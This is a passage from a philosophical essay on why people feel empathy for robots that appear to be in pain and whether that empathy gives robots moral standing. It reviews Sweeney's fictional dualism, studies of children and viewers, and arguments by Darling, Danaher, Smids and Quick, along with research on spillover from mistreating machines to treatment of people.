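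These remarks come closest to the evidence fictionalists need, because the same person reports the feeling and denies the belief. Yang and colleagues do not count the people who expressed both, so it is unclear how common the combination is. Many other viewers of the spider video just wondered whether the robot could still walk. In 2025 Yang and colleagues described the embarrassed sympathy as unique to the spider, but in 2026 they quoted a viewer of one of the more humanlike robots who wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings."

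The word "irrationally" is awkward for fictionalism. People who cry at a film do not usually apologise for being irrational, because they know why they are crying. The viewer who could not explain the hurt did not mention imagining anything. Her remark seems to fit better with the two-process account, on which people have a quick impression of suffering and then correct it, or with Radford's view that such feelings are incoherent. Sweeney can answer that people often do not notice that they have created a character, which is why they need her theory. If so, their remarks are evidence that they do not believe the robot feels pain, but not that they have imagined anything.

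Some viewers did mention their imagination. One who watched the two-legged robot wrote, "I imagined a small child being bullied." This looks like direct support for fictionalism, although the viewer may have been comparing the robot to a child instead of giving the robot a character of its own. A robot falling over can remind someone of a bullied child, and the thought of the child can upset them even if they feel nothing for the robot. Another viewer found it hard "not to think of the robot as a living creature", which fits Sweeney's description better.

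We can learn more from viewers' remarks than from their ratings. Anger averaged 3.04 for the spider video, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how humanlike the robots were, but the people in the videos also behaved differently. Several viewers thought that pulling off a robot's legs was a test of whether it would keep walking, whereas taunting a robot looks like bullying. Viewers may also have been angry with the bullies and not on the robot's behalf. Several wrote that anyone who treats a robot like that would probably treat people badly too.

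### Children who may believe it

The assumption that people know a robot is only a machine is least safe for young children. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy called Matt, who pushed Drew onto the ground and called Drew a mean name. Each child heard that Drew was either a boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children said whether this had hurt Drew and, if so, whether a teeny bit, a little bit or a lot. They also said whether Drew could feel anger, fear, hunger and happiness. The researchers asked 156 American adults the same questions. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

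| Question | Group | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did it hurt Drew? | Children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| | Adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| How much can Drew feel? | Children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| | Adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The children thought the robot was hurt nearly as much as the boy, but the adults mostly thought it was not hurt. The adults did grant it some mental abilities, giving it 1.79 for abilities such as memory and planning. So, like the people who judged Jimmy, they distinguished between what a robot can do and what it can feel.

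Adults hardly ever believe that teddy bears feel pain, yet some said that Drew, the toy bear, was hurt. They may have been talking about what happened in the story, or have meant that the bear was damaged. The robot scored no higher than the bear, so adults who said the robot was hurt need not have believed that it felt pain. A toy bear would be a useful comparison in experiments that ask adults to rate a robot's pain.

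The same reasoning makes the children's answers less striking. They gave the bear 2.04, though most of them probably knew from handling soft toys that these do not feel. When Reinecke and colleagues counted only whether a child said "yes" or "no", they found no significant difference between the boy, the robot and the bear. Perhaps the children were playing along with a story about characters called Drew. Reinecke and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and cite research suggesting that children who readily imagine what others are thinking do so both in role play and when treating objects as human.

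But the children thought Matt deserved almost as much punishment for hurting the robot (2.43) as for hurting the boy (2.58), and much less for hurting the toy bear (1.56). If they were pretending in the same way about the robot and the bear, it is unclear why they would have punished Matt less for hurting the bear. They may have been less sure that the robot was only a thing, or they may have thought that robots are expensive. The researchers did not ask for their reasons.

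Reinecke and colleagues designed a test in which children who were only pretending would have to give up something real. They gave each of another 151 children, aged 5 to 10, four tokens to exchange for a prize, and let them give away as many as they liked to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The children gave significantly more to the boy and to the robot than to the rock, but none of the other differences was significant. The researchers reasoned that children who were only pretending that the rock mattered would give it nothing, yet some children gave it tokens. It seems more likely that giving up a token was a poor test of belief than that these children believed the rock mattered. They chose in front of an experimenter, which may have made them generous. A child absorbed in a game may also well offer a real biscuit to a doll. Whatever led children to give tokens to the rock could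 also have led them to give some to the robot.

The change with age is more consistent. In a separate experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, older children were less inclined to say that a robot could feel hunger or fear, and thought it more acceptable to push one over. In research by Kahn and colleagues, described by Reinecke and colleagues, children watched an experimenter mistreat a robot. Those aged 15 were less likely than those aged 9 or 12 to see it as having a mind and deserving moral treatment. These results fit the view that many young children half believe in a robot's feelings and gradually stop, but they also fit the view that older children are just less willing to play along with an adult's story. It would therefore be rash to assume either belief or make-believe in a six-year-old who lets go of the whimpering robot's arm.

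### People with dementia

Fictionalism does not explain the concern of care-home residents with dementia who take a robotic cat for a real one, but it is hard to say how many residents make this mistake. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* examines 26 studies to find which reactions show that a robot has deceived someone, and reports that existing definitions of deception make it difficult to tell when deception occurs or how far it goes. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, for example, count a person as deceived only if the robot's design misleads her into believing that it is a real human or animal. John Danaher's definition is wider, since it requires only that a robot's signals create a misleading impression. A resident who knows that the cat is a machine but thinks it is pleased to see her would count as deceived under Danaher's definition but not under Sorell and Draper's, even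 though her belief about what the robot feels is false.

Most of the evidence in the 26 studies comes from researchers' and caregivers' reports of what residents said and did. Stroking a robot and talking to it are poor evidence of belief, because people without dementia also do these things with PARO and even with a Roomba. A remark such as "he's hungry" is as ambiguous from a resident as from anyone else. Asking a resident what she meant may not help much if she has trouble following the question, or if her view of the robot changes from one day to the next. Researchers could instead watch what she does when it matters, for example whether she saves some of her own dinner for the robot cat every evening.

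Whether a resident believes in the robot's pain also affects how much protection she needs from people who might exploit her concern.

### A test that would separate fiction from belief

None of these researchers designed their experiments to test fictional dualism or make-believe. To do that, they would have to change what is true in the fiction without changing the facts about the machine, and then change people's beliefs about the machine without changing the fiction. The robot with the bent arm would work for both tests.

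Each participant would bend the robot's arm once, hear the whimper and see the recoil. The experimenter would explain that a scriptwriter had given the robot a character. Half of the participants would hear that the character is a timid creature with a sore elbow, and the rest that it is a practical joker who whimpers to make people jump and is never hurt. The machine, the sound and the movement would be the same for everyone. The experimenter would also tell half of each group that the engineers who built the robot are certain it feels nothing, and tell the other half that the engineers disagree about whether it feels anything. Participants who heard about the disagreement would need to learn the truth afterwards. After waiting a minute for any flinch to pass, the experimenter would offer everyone a small payment for each further time they bent the arm.

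If people pity an imagined character, they should bend the robot's arm more readily when it is scripted as a joker than as a timid creature, whatever the engineers think. If they hold back because the robot might really be in pain, the engineers' disagreement should make them more reluctant, and the script should make little difference. If they respond to the whimper out of habit, as the media equation implies, neither the script nor the engineers' disagreement should matter much.

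Moral typecasting could also explain a difference between the two characters, because people find it harder to see a practical joker as a victim. The experimenter could check this by asking separately how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that the machine itself felt anything, and whether the character was in pain. On the fictionalist account, the script should change only the answers about the character. On the typecasting account, people should also think it less likely that the machine playing the joker felt anything. Asking both questions also means that people who hold both eliminativism and fictionalism don't have to choose between them.

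Some people will not take the question about the robot literally, so another group should do the same experiment with a hand puppet whose operator whimpers when the puppet's arm bends. The puppet would serve the same purpose as the toy bear in Reinecke's experiment. If people put the chance that the puppet felt something at 4% on average, an average of 4% for the robot would not be evidence that people believed it felt anything.

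Sweeney's model and the depiction theory would make slightly different predictions. If people ignored the scriptwriter's character and made up their own, the script would have no effect, and Sweeney could reasonably say that this didn't count against her model. The experimenter should therefore ask participants to describe the character in their own words, and see whether their reluctance follows the script, which would favour Clark and Fischer, or their own version of it, which would favour Sweeney.

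The experiment would need about 350 people, not counting those who handle the puppet, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two halves of the sample. Comparing people with different stances may be more important, but it would take considerably more people. An average might not show that the engineers' disagreement influenced only the agnostics and that the script influenced only those who were sure the robot felt nothing. In that case, fictionalism would be true of some of the people who let go of the arm, and the others would have let go out of ordinary caution.

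## Whether the response gives robots moral standing

Even if an experiment showed, as fictionalists hope, that most people who let go of the whimpering robot's arm pitied a character they had imagined, it would leave open whether they owe the robot anything. Sweeney thinks her explanation removes one popular reason for giving robots rights. Her opponents think that people's feelings for a robot, their relationships with it or its behaviour can matter morally, wherever the feelings come from.

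### Sweeney's argument

Sweeney moves from the explanation to the moral conclusion in a few sentences, which amount to this:

1. When people feel empathy for a robot that seems to be hurt, they feel it for a fictional character.
2. Empathy for a fictional character gives nobody a reason to grant rights.
3. Therefore, people's empathy for a robot that seems to be hurt gives nobody a reason to grant the robot rights.

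She means this to cover moral consideration as well as legal rights. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether they are true.

No experiment has yet established the first premise, and at best it is true of some people. Anyone who lets go out of caution has a reason whose strength depends on how likely it is that the robot feels something. Sweeney's argument does not affect that reason.

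In support of the second premise, Sweeney points out that films can make audiences cry, yet hardly anyone wants a law to stop screenwriters from hurting their characters. This could be because feelings about fiction never matter morally, or because nobody is hurt when a character is. The second explanation seems better, because if a director injured an actor to get a convincing scene, the audience might still cry for the character, but people would want to protect the actor. The premise therefore holds only if it concerns what people owe the character. Pity for a character doesn't show whether the person or thing playing the part is suffering.

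Sweeney also says that emotional reactions to fiction have no real-life consequences, which is too strong. Many readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* wept over its characters and turned against slavery. Pity for an invented being can therefore draw attention to real ones in the same position. This does not refute her premise, because the readers wanted to free real people rather than Tom.

Her conclusion is also narrower than it may look. She accepts that robots might get rights for other reasons, "just not for this one". To show that the robot on the table has no moral standing, she needs a further premise:

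4. Present robots feel nothing, and nothing else about them gives them moral standing.

Fictional dualism cannot establish this premise, because people can invent a character for something that feels as easily as for something that doesn't. Sweeney says that people can currently enjoy robots without granting them rights because of what goes on inside the robots. She assumes that robots feel nothing, though others have given reasons, such as robots' lack of a nervous system. The case against robots' moral standing rests mostly on the fourth premise, and if that premise is false, fictional dualism can't show that robots lack standing. The model contributes an answer to people who say that hurting a robot must be wrong because it feels so wrong.

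Sweeney also gives a practical argument against granting PARO an animal's rights. PARO comforts people who cannot look after a living thing, and it would be much less useful if somebody had to check that its users were not abusing it. This may be a reason to hope that PARO has no moral standing, but it isn't evidence that it has none. Sweeney blurs this difference when she says that it is arguably up to us how to categorise robots, because people can decide whether the law treats PARO as property but not whether it suffers.

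### Protection modelled on animal cruelty laws

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) explored whether the emotions people project onto robotic companions could lead to limited legal protection, similar to the laws against animal abuse. In the IEEE Spectrum article of the same title, she says that social robots are not inherently different from toasters, but that people perceive them differently. She assumes that society wants to protect animals "regardless of their capacities, because of our personal attachments to ..." (quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling*, 2013). If so, consistency is a reason to protect robots that people are equally attached to.

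This assumption has some historical support. According to the RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?*, relationships and empathy have done more for animal welfare than ethical theories have. For example, some communities that eat cows are appalled at the thought of eating horses. These attachments explain which animals people have protected, but they don't show which animals deserve protection, since cows don't matter less than horses just because fewer people are fond of them. A law based on people's affections would also protect charming robots and neglect ugly ones, regardless of which could suffer.

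Darling's proposal is stronger if it concerns only the law. Governments protect old churches for the sake of people who care about them, and could protect companion robots for the same reason. Sweeney would object to such a law, but fictional dualism does not rule it out. The law would not imply that robots had moral standing, because people would owe the protection to one another.

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) accept that people can train both robots and animals and become attached to them, and that both can help or harm people. But they find the comparison misleading as a guide to moral standing, because animals suffer and robots do not. They expect this difference to remain, and say that talk of a future robot's suffering could only be metaphorical.

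Danaher replies in *Are robots like animals?* (2019) that they assert this without really arguing for it. His complaint is fair when applied to future machines. An engineer who calls a sensor reading "pain" is speaking metaphorically, but it doesn't follow that no state of any machine could be pain. Sweeney's claim about present robots is easier to defend. Danaher also points out that "animal" covers both sea slugs and chimpanzees, so comparing robots to animals is not very informative until someone specifies which animal.

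The comparison may work better for legal liability. The owner of a horse that bolts may have to pay for the damage, and some writers would treat owners of unpredictable robots the same way. Johnson and Verdicchio would also hold people liable, but on the grounds that robots are manufactured products. Danaher argues that even this question involves moral standing. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Farmers do not have to fit their bulls with such devices, probably because people would think it cruel, so an animal's moral standing limits how much control the law requires of its owner. Few people would object to a switch that stopped the robot on the table from pulling back its arm, even if they felt sorry for it when it whimpered.

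### Respecting the appearance of humanity

Kant held that people must never treat humanity merely as a means. Sven Nyholm extends this idea to the appearance of humanity. As Sweeney describes Nyholm's view, an emotional response to a robot can be evidence that the robot appears to have humanity. People should then not treat the robot merely as a means, because valuing humanity includes valuing its appearance. This could explain why it seems wrong to beat a lifelike android that feels nothing, much as it seems wrong to spit on somebody's portrait.

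Nyholm's view applies less well to the bent arm, because the robot on the table whimpers like a small animal, as Pleo does. The mine-clearing robot, similarly, looked like an insect. One could extend the view again to cover the appearance of sentience, but this would need a new justification, since for Kant people matter because they can reason, and a whimper is not a sign of reasoning.

Sweeney could also reply that the victim in a film's murder scene appears far more convincingly human than any current robot, yet few people think filming such a scene disrespects humanity. Nyholm's defenders might say that a director depicts a murder for a purpose audiences understand, whereas someone who beats an android for fun shows contempt. But this reply makes the wrong depend on the attacker's attitude. It also means that people respect the android for humanity's sake rather than its own, so the android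 lacks moral standing as the term is used here.

Nyholm advises against making humanoid robots unless they bring a clear and morally significant benefit, as they might in therapy (reported in Nyholm et al.). Following this advice would spare people some hard questions about how to treat such robots, whether or not he is right about respect.

### Standing that comes from relationships

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel object to the usual approach of first asking whether something has a property such as sentience and then deciding how to treat it. In *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022), Oliver Quick quotes Gunkel's claim that others confront us and oblige us to respond "even before we know anything at all about them". Coeckelbergh suggests remaining agnostic about what goes on inside a robot and looking at how it appears to people and how they interact with it. On this relational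 view, a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it.

Nyholm et al. describe several versions of this view. Chris Wareham draws on the Ubuntu idea that "we become persons through other persons", and argues that robots could become persons the same way if people welcomed them into the moral community. Janina Loh regards treating a robot as a friend as a capability rather than a shortcoming. Müller thinks such views are deeply misguided. He says that someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot itself, just as one cannot wrong a pencil or a toaster.

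The relational view accurately describes much of everyday life. For example, parents care for a newborn without first investigating whether it is sentient. Its supporters can also point to times when people used lists of supposedly essential properties to exclude other human beings.

Sweeney would say that people who befriend a robot have a relationship with a character they invented, and that this relationship creates no duties to the machine. A relationalist could answer that Sweeney calls the character fictional only because she has already decided that nothing inside the robot corresponds to it. This is partly right, since Sweeney does rely on a belief about what is inside the robot, but people's relationship with the robot cannot show that the belief is false.

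A harder problem for the relational view is that if moral standing depended on actual relationships, someone whom her whole community shunned would have no standing. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would certainly reject this, because they want people to respond to others more generously. But to explain why the community is wrong, they need a reason that doesn't depend on how its members already relate to her. Her capacity to suffer is an obvious reason, but it is a property of hers rather than a relationship. They could say instead that encountering her is enough to create an obligation. But then encountering the whimpering robot might create one too, though perhaps only an obligation to find out more before bending its arm again.

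### Behaviour as evidence

*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* examines the relational view together with Danaher's ethical behaviourism. Danaher does not ask people to ignore properties such as sentience. He argues that behaviour is the only practical way to find out about them. The argument of Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2019) runs:

1. If a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to something that most people agree has significant moral status, people should give the robot the same status.
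2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such things.
3. Therefore, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

A robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a dog if it consistently behaves like one in the respects that matter. Danaher accepts that a dog may have moral status because it can feel. But nobody can observe the dog's feelings directly, so people infer them from its yelping and recoiling. If a robot behaves the same way, he says, people must either conclude that it has feelings too or reconsider their reason for thinking the dog does.

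To show that a robot's materials should not disqualify it from moral standing, Danaher imagines someone learning that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. The spouse is as loving as ever, and it would be cruel to conclude that they no longer mattered morally.

On Danaher's view, the origin of people's empathy is irrelevant. An onlooker may well have imagined a character, but the robot's behaviour is still evidence of what it feels. One whimper is not enough evidence, however. Danaher describes a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him running and jumping the next day, you have good reason to think he was pretending. Similarly, the later behaviour of the robot on the table counts against its being in pain, since it never protects the elbow or avoids the person who bent it. Danaher's argument therefore gives it no moral standing,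 although he thinks the threshold may be quite low and that robots may soon cross it, if they have not already.

In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, the philosopher Jilles Smids (2020) objects that people should use all the available evidence. He argues that inferring a mind from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of that behaviour. When a dog screams and shrinks away after a kick, the best explanation is that it feels pain. But if a robot dog behaves the same way, it is much more plausible that engineers designed it to simulate pain. Nobody currently knows how to build a robot dog that feels pain, and adding pain would make the robot harder to build without improving its outward behaviour.

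Smids treats a robot's materials as evidence for or against its ability to feel, but he does not claim that only living things can feel. Kevin Warwick has grown networks of rat neurons and connected them to robots. If such a network had as many neurons as a human brain, organised in three dimensions, its biology would be a reason to think it might be conscious, even if the robot did little.

Danaher answers a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller by pointing out that breeders already design animals to some extent, and that nobody should deny a child moral status because of genetic engineering. Smids replies that design matters here because it explains the robot dog's scream without assuming that it feels pain, so the objection doesn't apply to designed things in general.

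Danaher's defenders might argue that design and pain can both explain a robot's yelp. Evolution explains why dogs yelp when injured, but they also yelp because it hurts. The yelp's design is strong evidence against pain only if engineers could produce the yelp without pain. They clearly can for the robot on the table. This might be less clear if they had trained a robot to protect itself and it had begun to cry out without anyone planning it. Smids concedes that it might be impossible to build a machine that behaves exactly as if it were self-aware without being self-aware. But he doubts this, because people respond so readily to simple social cues.

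Smids therefore has the better argument about present robots, and it gives Sweeney's fourth premise the support it needs. But he also makes her task harder by arguing that we must decide which property matters, such as sentience or having interests, before we can assess a robot's moral standing. Sweeney mostly writes as though the property that matters is the capacity to feel.

Sharkey also objects that Danaher speculates about robots with little reference to the scientific evidence on animal pain. Danaher could accept much of that evidence, since many of the biologists' tests concern behaviour. Those tests would make his standard harder to meet, because an animal in pain changes its behaviour in many ways that a recorded whimper does not imitate.

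### Empathy with an "experiencing Other"

Quick starts from what it is like to see a robot in apparent pain. He distinguishes working out what someone feels, coming to feel it oneself, and a more basic kind of empathy that involves no inference. A person who sees a man crying may simply see that he is sad. Quick takes this third idea from Edith Stein and Max Scheler, who belonged to the phenomenological tradition, in which philosophers study experience as people undergo it. He argues from four premises:

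1. People's feelings for a robot are genuine, and of the same kind as their feelings for a human.
2. The experience of meeting an "experiencing Other" is of one kind, whatever the Other really is.
3. When people perceive an action as intentional, they perceive it as coming from an experiencing Other.
4. People owe moral consideration to Others whom they perceive as experiencing.

It follows that someone who sees the robot as hurt already owes it at least "minimal" consideration. If she ignored what she saw, she would be doing something like what Scheler called brutality, which is disregarding experiences one has recognised through feeling. This conflicts with Sweeney's advice about toggling, because on Quick's account a person who reminds herself that the robot is only a machine to dismiss her empathy is rejecting part of her own experience.

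Sweeney could accept most of the first three premises, since she agrees that pity for a robot can feel just like pity for an animal. The fourth premise is much less plausible. Quick borrows an example from Stein in which someone loves a person who turns out to be quite different from who they thought. The love was genuine, but they had loved a phantom, and it does not follow that they owe the phantom anything. Film audiences also see sadness in a character's face without inferring it, so the premise seems to imply that they owe the character consideration too.

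Quick's treatment of people who feel no empathy raises another difficulty. He says that someone who genuinely sees a robot as a thing makes no moral mistake by disregarding it, and calls this "a correct processing of the data". But he thinks that seeing a human being as a thing is dehumanising and wrong. The obvious difference is that the human has experiences and the robot does not, so Quick's account also seems to depend on whether something has experiences.

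A weaker version of his argument is more convincing, and Sweeney could accept it. Empathy could give people a reason to stop and check whether anything is being hurt, but that reason would no longer hold if they found that nothing was. Quick allows for this by saying that people can revise the judgements involved in sympathy. The person at the table would let go when the robot whimpered, look at the sensor and speaker, and conclude that she could bend the arm again.

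### Two robots and one bent arm

Two robots could look the same and behave the same when someone bends an arm, but work differently inside. In the first, the elbow sensor just triggers a recording and a motor. The second also monitors the condition of its body, and bending its arm causes a state that it has learned to avoid and that interrupts whatever else it is doing. According to some theories, pain is a state that plays this kind of role, whatever the system is made of, while according to others a machine without a living body would feel nothing.

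No such robot seems to exist yet, since engineers have built only pain reflexes. The table shows what an observer should do about the two robots on each view.

| View | What the observer should do | Does the difference inside matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | Treat the first as a machine, and ask whether the second can feel | Yes |
| Darling | Consider the same legal protection for both, if people are equally attached to them | No |
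| Johnson and Verdicchio | Treat both as machines | No |
| Nyholm | Treat both with respect if they appear human | No |
| Coeckelbergh and Gunkel | Respond to each as she encounters it | Not at the outset |
| Danaher | Test both further, and treat them alike if they keep behaving alike | Only if it is observable |
| Smids | Find out how engineers designed and built each one | Yes, as evidence |
| Quick | Give minimal consideration to either one if she sees it as hurt | No |

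Danaher's position is the least clear. He counts the workings of a brain as behaviour because scanners can record them, so a technician who opened both robots could presumably observe a relevant difference. But he gives brain activity weight because scientists have matched it to what people say and do, for example by asking people in a scanner when they feel pleasure. Nobody has matched the second robot's states to similar reports or behaviour.

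He would probably advise the observer to look for other outward signs, such as whether the second robot protects its arm afterwards, or gives up something it needs to avoid the person who bent the arm. If both robots got the same result on every such test, he would have to treat them alike. He says that nobody could confirm that something was a "zombie", which behaves like a person but feels nothing, because no evidence could outweigh the behaviour. Smids would still look at how the robots work, although he would need a theory of pain to interpret what he found.

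An observer who habitually treats displays of pain as fiction could miss the difference between a robot that only displays pain and one that feels it, just as a film audience could assume an actor's scream is part of the performance when he has really broken his leg. Her pity doesn't reveal the difference either, because she pities both robots equally, but it might at least make her wonder about them. If she has learned to get over her pity by remembering that a robot is a machine, she will do the same with the robot that feels pain. That robot is a machine too, but this doesn't settle whether it feels pain.

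Sweeney could avoid this with a small change to her advice: after setting the character aside, people should ask what is known about the machine instead of assuming that it feels nothing. Her model allows for this because it keeps the character and the machine separate. But most users could not answer that question themselves. Nyholm et al. propose warning systems that would alert people to a robot's particular capabilities, and these could also include whether experts disagree about its capacity for pain. The manufacturer would have to be honest about this, and a company whose product might be able to suffer would have a reason not to disclose it.

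While the experts disagree, the observer loses almost nothing by letting go of both arms, but other decisions are harder. Smids points out that people can also give robots too much moral status, giving them care that other people need or even risking their lives to save them. Firefighters deciding whether to go back into a burning building for the second robot would need some idea of how likely it was to feel anything. They could not get this from their pity or from knowing that people invent characters for robots.

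## Indirect harm, character and manipulation

If the robot on the table feels nothing, bending its arm doesn't wrong it, but could still be wrong for other reasons. Someone who does it for fun might become less kind to people, or teach a watching child that hurting others is acceptable. She might also show something bad about her character, even if nobody suffers. Another worry is that the robot's makers could use the whimper to get money or information out of people who know that it is only a recording.

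### From Kant's dog to robots

Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals, because animals lack judgement. But he thought a man who has his dog shot because it is no longer useful to him damages his own kindness, which he needs in his dealings with people. Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, quotes another passage, in which Kant objects even to the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, because it weakens a feeling that prepares people for morality. Kant considers cruelty to animals worse, since it dulls people's sympathy with suffering. Navon places robots nearer to animals than to lifeless natural things, although robots are lifeless too, because people attribute mental states to them and respond to them emotionally. Anne Gerdes says that people have duties regarding robots, but not duties to them.

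Kate Darling supports legal protection for social robots to discourage behaviour that would be harmful elsewhere. She draws on Kant's argument, which concerns the effect of cruelty on the person who commits it. As evidence, she cites abuse-reporting laws in many US states, which recognise that cruelty to animals and cruelty to children often go together. David Levy, who also supports robot rights, is more concerned about the effect on those who watch. If children see their parents scream at a robot or hit it, he says, they may come to think that people can be treated this way too.

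Mistreating a robot might also upset onlookers. Gizmodo's *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?* gives the hypothetical example of older children "torturing" a robotic toy on a playground in front of a child who loves a similar one at home.

In an interview with the MIT Alumni Association, Darling said "We don't know the answer" to whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller, but she said it might if people got used to it.

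### Sweeney's replies

Sweeney answers these arguments in her 2022 paper on indirect harms. She first points out that a correlation between hurting animals and hurting people does not show that one causes the other, because an aggressive person may do both. The same applies to robots. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) links verbal abuse of robots to a wider antisocial tendency, but the tendency could easily have come first. In BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, one of the researchers behind a 2015 study of empathy and the treatment of robots similarly says that even if empathetic people treat robots differently, that doesn't tell us whether beating up robots makes people more violent.

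A correlation between cruelty to animals and violence toward people can still be useful, because a social worker who learns that a parent tortures animals has a reason to check on the children, whichever kind of cruelty came first. But the correlation gives no reason to expect that banning cruelty to robots would protect anybody.

Sweeney also thinks Kant's argument works less well for robots than for animals, because people believe that a dog yelps from pain and don't believe this of a robot. A child who sees her father hit a crashed laptop does not conclude that he may hit people, and she would conclude this from seeing him hit a robot only if she classed robots with people in some way. In a note, Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues suggesting that children do not carry conversational habits from artificial agents into their general conversations with humans.

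Other research points the other way. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, describe a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers reported that children's loud, aggressive tone towards the assistant often carried over into conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son shouted when ignored because he had found that Google responded to shouting. The study observed only a few households, and the boy seems to have learned that shouting gets attention rather than that cruelty is acceptable. Still, he didn't need to believe that the assistant had feelings to pick up the habit.

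That matters for Sweeney's second reply, because Kant worried that people's feelings would become dull, and feelings for robots do not seem to depend on belief. If so, someone who learns to ignore the robot's whimper is practising ignoring her own pity, whatever she believes about the robot. She won't necessarily ignore a person's cry, though. Surgeons get used to cutting into people, and they don't generally become callous at home. But her lack of belief in the robot's pain does not by itself show that the practice is harmless.

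The same difficulty affects her reply to the idea that people could learn violence by practising on robots. The philosopher Marcus Schulzke argues that video games do not teach people to kill, because pressing a button is nothing like firing a gun, just as mastering Guitar Hero does not help anyone play the guitar. Sweeney concedes that this defence works less well for robots, since kicking a robot is very like kicking a person. She imagines that a student who learned self-defence by fighting a robot and then faced a human would notice the warmth, the sweat and the give of the flesh, which the robot lacked. More importantly, she says, hurting a living thing feels emotionally different from damaging a robot to someone who believes that robots cannot be hurt. She would be more afraid of someone who kills an insect without a thought than of someone who needlessly damages a robot.

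She offers no measurements to support this, and it fits poorly with her view that pity for a robot can feel the same as pity for an animal. She could reply that the two feel alike to an onlooker but not to the person doing the damage. But the people in Geneva who would not hit a Pleo were holding the hammer themselves, and at least some of them seem to have found the task very difficult.

### Video games and boxing

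Sweeney compares the worry about robots to earlier panics over violent video games. In *Mortal Kombat*, players kill their opponents' characters, sometimes by pulling out their organs, and everyone knows that no real person is in pain. After several school shootings in the United States in the late 1990s, newspapers and politicians blamed such games. Sweeney follows Karen Sternheimer, who pointed out that many of the shooters were depressed or felt excluded at school, and that few articles gave these explanations much weight.

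Sweeney goes further and claims that gaming seems to be good for adolescents. She cites research finding that those who play games, even the most violent ones, tend to be closer to their families, have better mental health and use fewer drugs. But this is also a correlation, and teenagers with happy homes may have more time and money for games. Sweeney makes much the same causal inference here that she warns against when correlations count against games.

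Her sources on games date from 2002 to 2010, so they are a weak basis for claims about games today. MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* calls the questions about violent games unresolved. Games could easily make some players slightly more aggressive in everyday life without causing shootings, and evidence about shootings would not reveal that. The comparison therefore supports caution about bans but is not good evidence that hurting robots is harmless.

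She uses boxing to make a narrower point. Millions of people, including children, watch boxers injure each other, and the law allows it. If some people's distress at watching violence were enough reason to ban hurting robots, it would also be enough to ban boxing. This seems right, but it only rebuts the argument from onlookers' distress.

Sweeney notes that in games and sports nobody gets hurt without consenting, and the violence is confined to a screen or governed by the rules of a sport. She thinks these two features may explain why games and sports could work as a safe outlet for aggression, and suggests that wrecking robots might do the same. Wrecking robots shares the first feature but often lacks the second, because someone can kick a delivery robot on the pavement or a companion robot in the living room, where no such rules apply. Her comparison is therefore a better argument for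 a place where people pay to smash robots than for smashing them anywhere.

### Measuring spillover from machines to people

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested whether dealing with a machine changes how people treat the next human they meet. In two experiments, 4,171 American adults played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both do better if they cooperate than if they are both selfish. Participants played ten rounds with a program described as either a bot or a person, then ten rounds with a real person.

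Participants who thought they had first played a bot cooperated less with their second partner, a real person. Their odds of cooperating were about half those of the other participants in the first experiment, and about three-quarters in the second. In the first experiment, they were also more likely to suspect that their second partner was not real, which could explain the result. The difference in suspicion disappeared in the second experiment, but they still cooperated less.

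Before the game in the second experiment, people also reported how much empathy they had for their first partner. They reported less for bots, which statistically accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation with humans. The pattern resembles the one Kant described, but Harrell and Traeger measured empathy rather than changing it, so people who feel more for a bot may just be more cooperative in general.

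The partner's behaviour also mattered. People were more cooperative with the next person if their first partner had always cooperated or had copied the player's previous move, while a consistently selfish partner made them less cooperative over time. Harrell and Traeger found no sign that these effects were weaker when the first partner was a bot. This counts against the idea that how people deal with machines doesn't affect how they deal with humans. It does not show that hurting a robot makes people callous, since the bots had no bodies and showed no pain. The study also had no group that skipped the first game, so perhaps playing with a supposed human made people more cooperative and playing with a bot had no effect.

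A second study comes closer to mistreatment. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American supervisors to work on two tasks with ChatGPT while praising it, blaming it, being angry with it or staying neutral. Those in the blame group told it that it should be ashamed of its answers. Participants then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten an important product test. The table gives the average email ratings for the two groups that differed.

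| What the emails expressed | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

Bernays and colleagues do not report that blame made the emails harsher than a neutral tone did. The result may therefore reflect praise making people gentler, rather than rudeness to machines making them harsher. Participants also wrote the 151 emails soon after the tasks, and those told to shame ChatGPT for poor work may have carried on in the same style when the next task was also about poor work.

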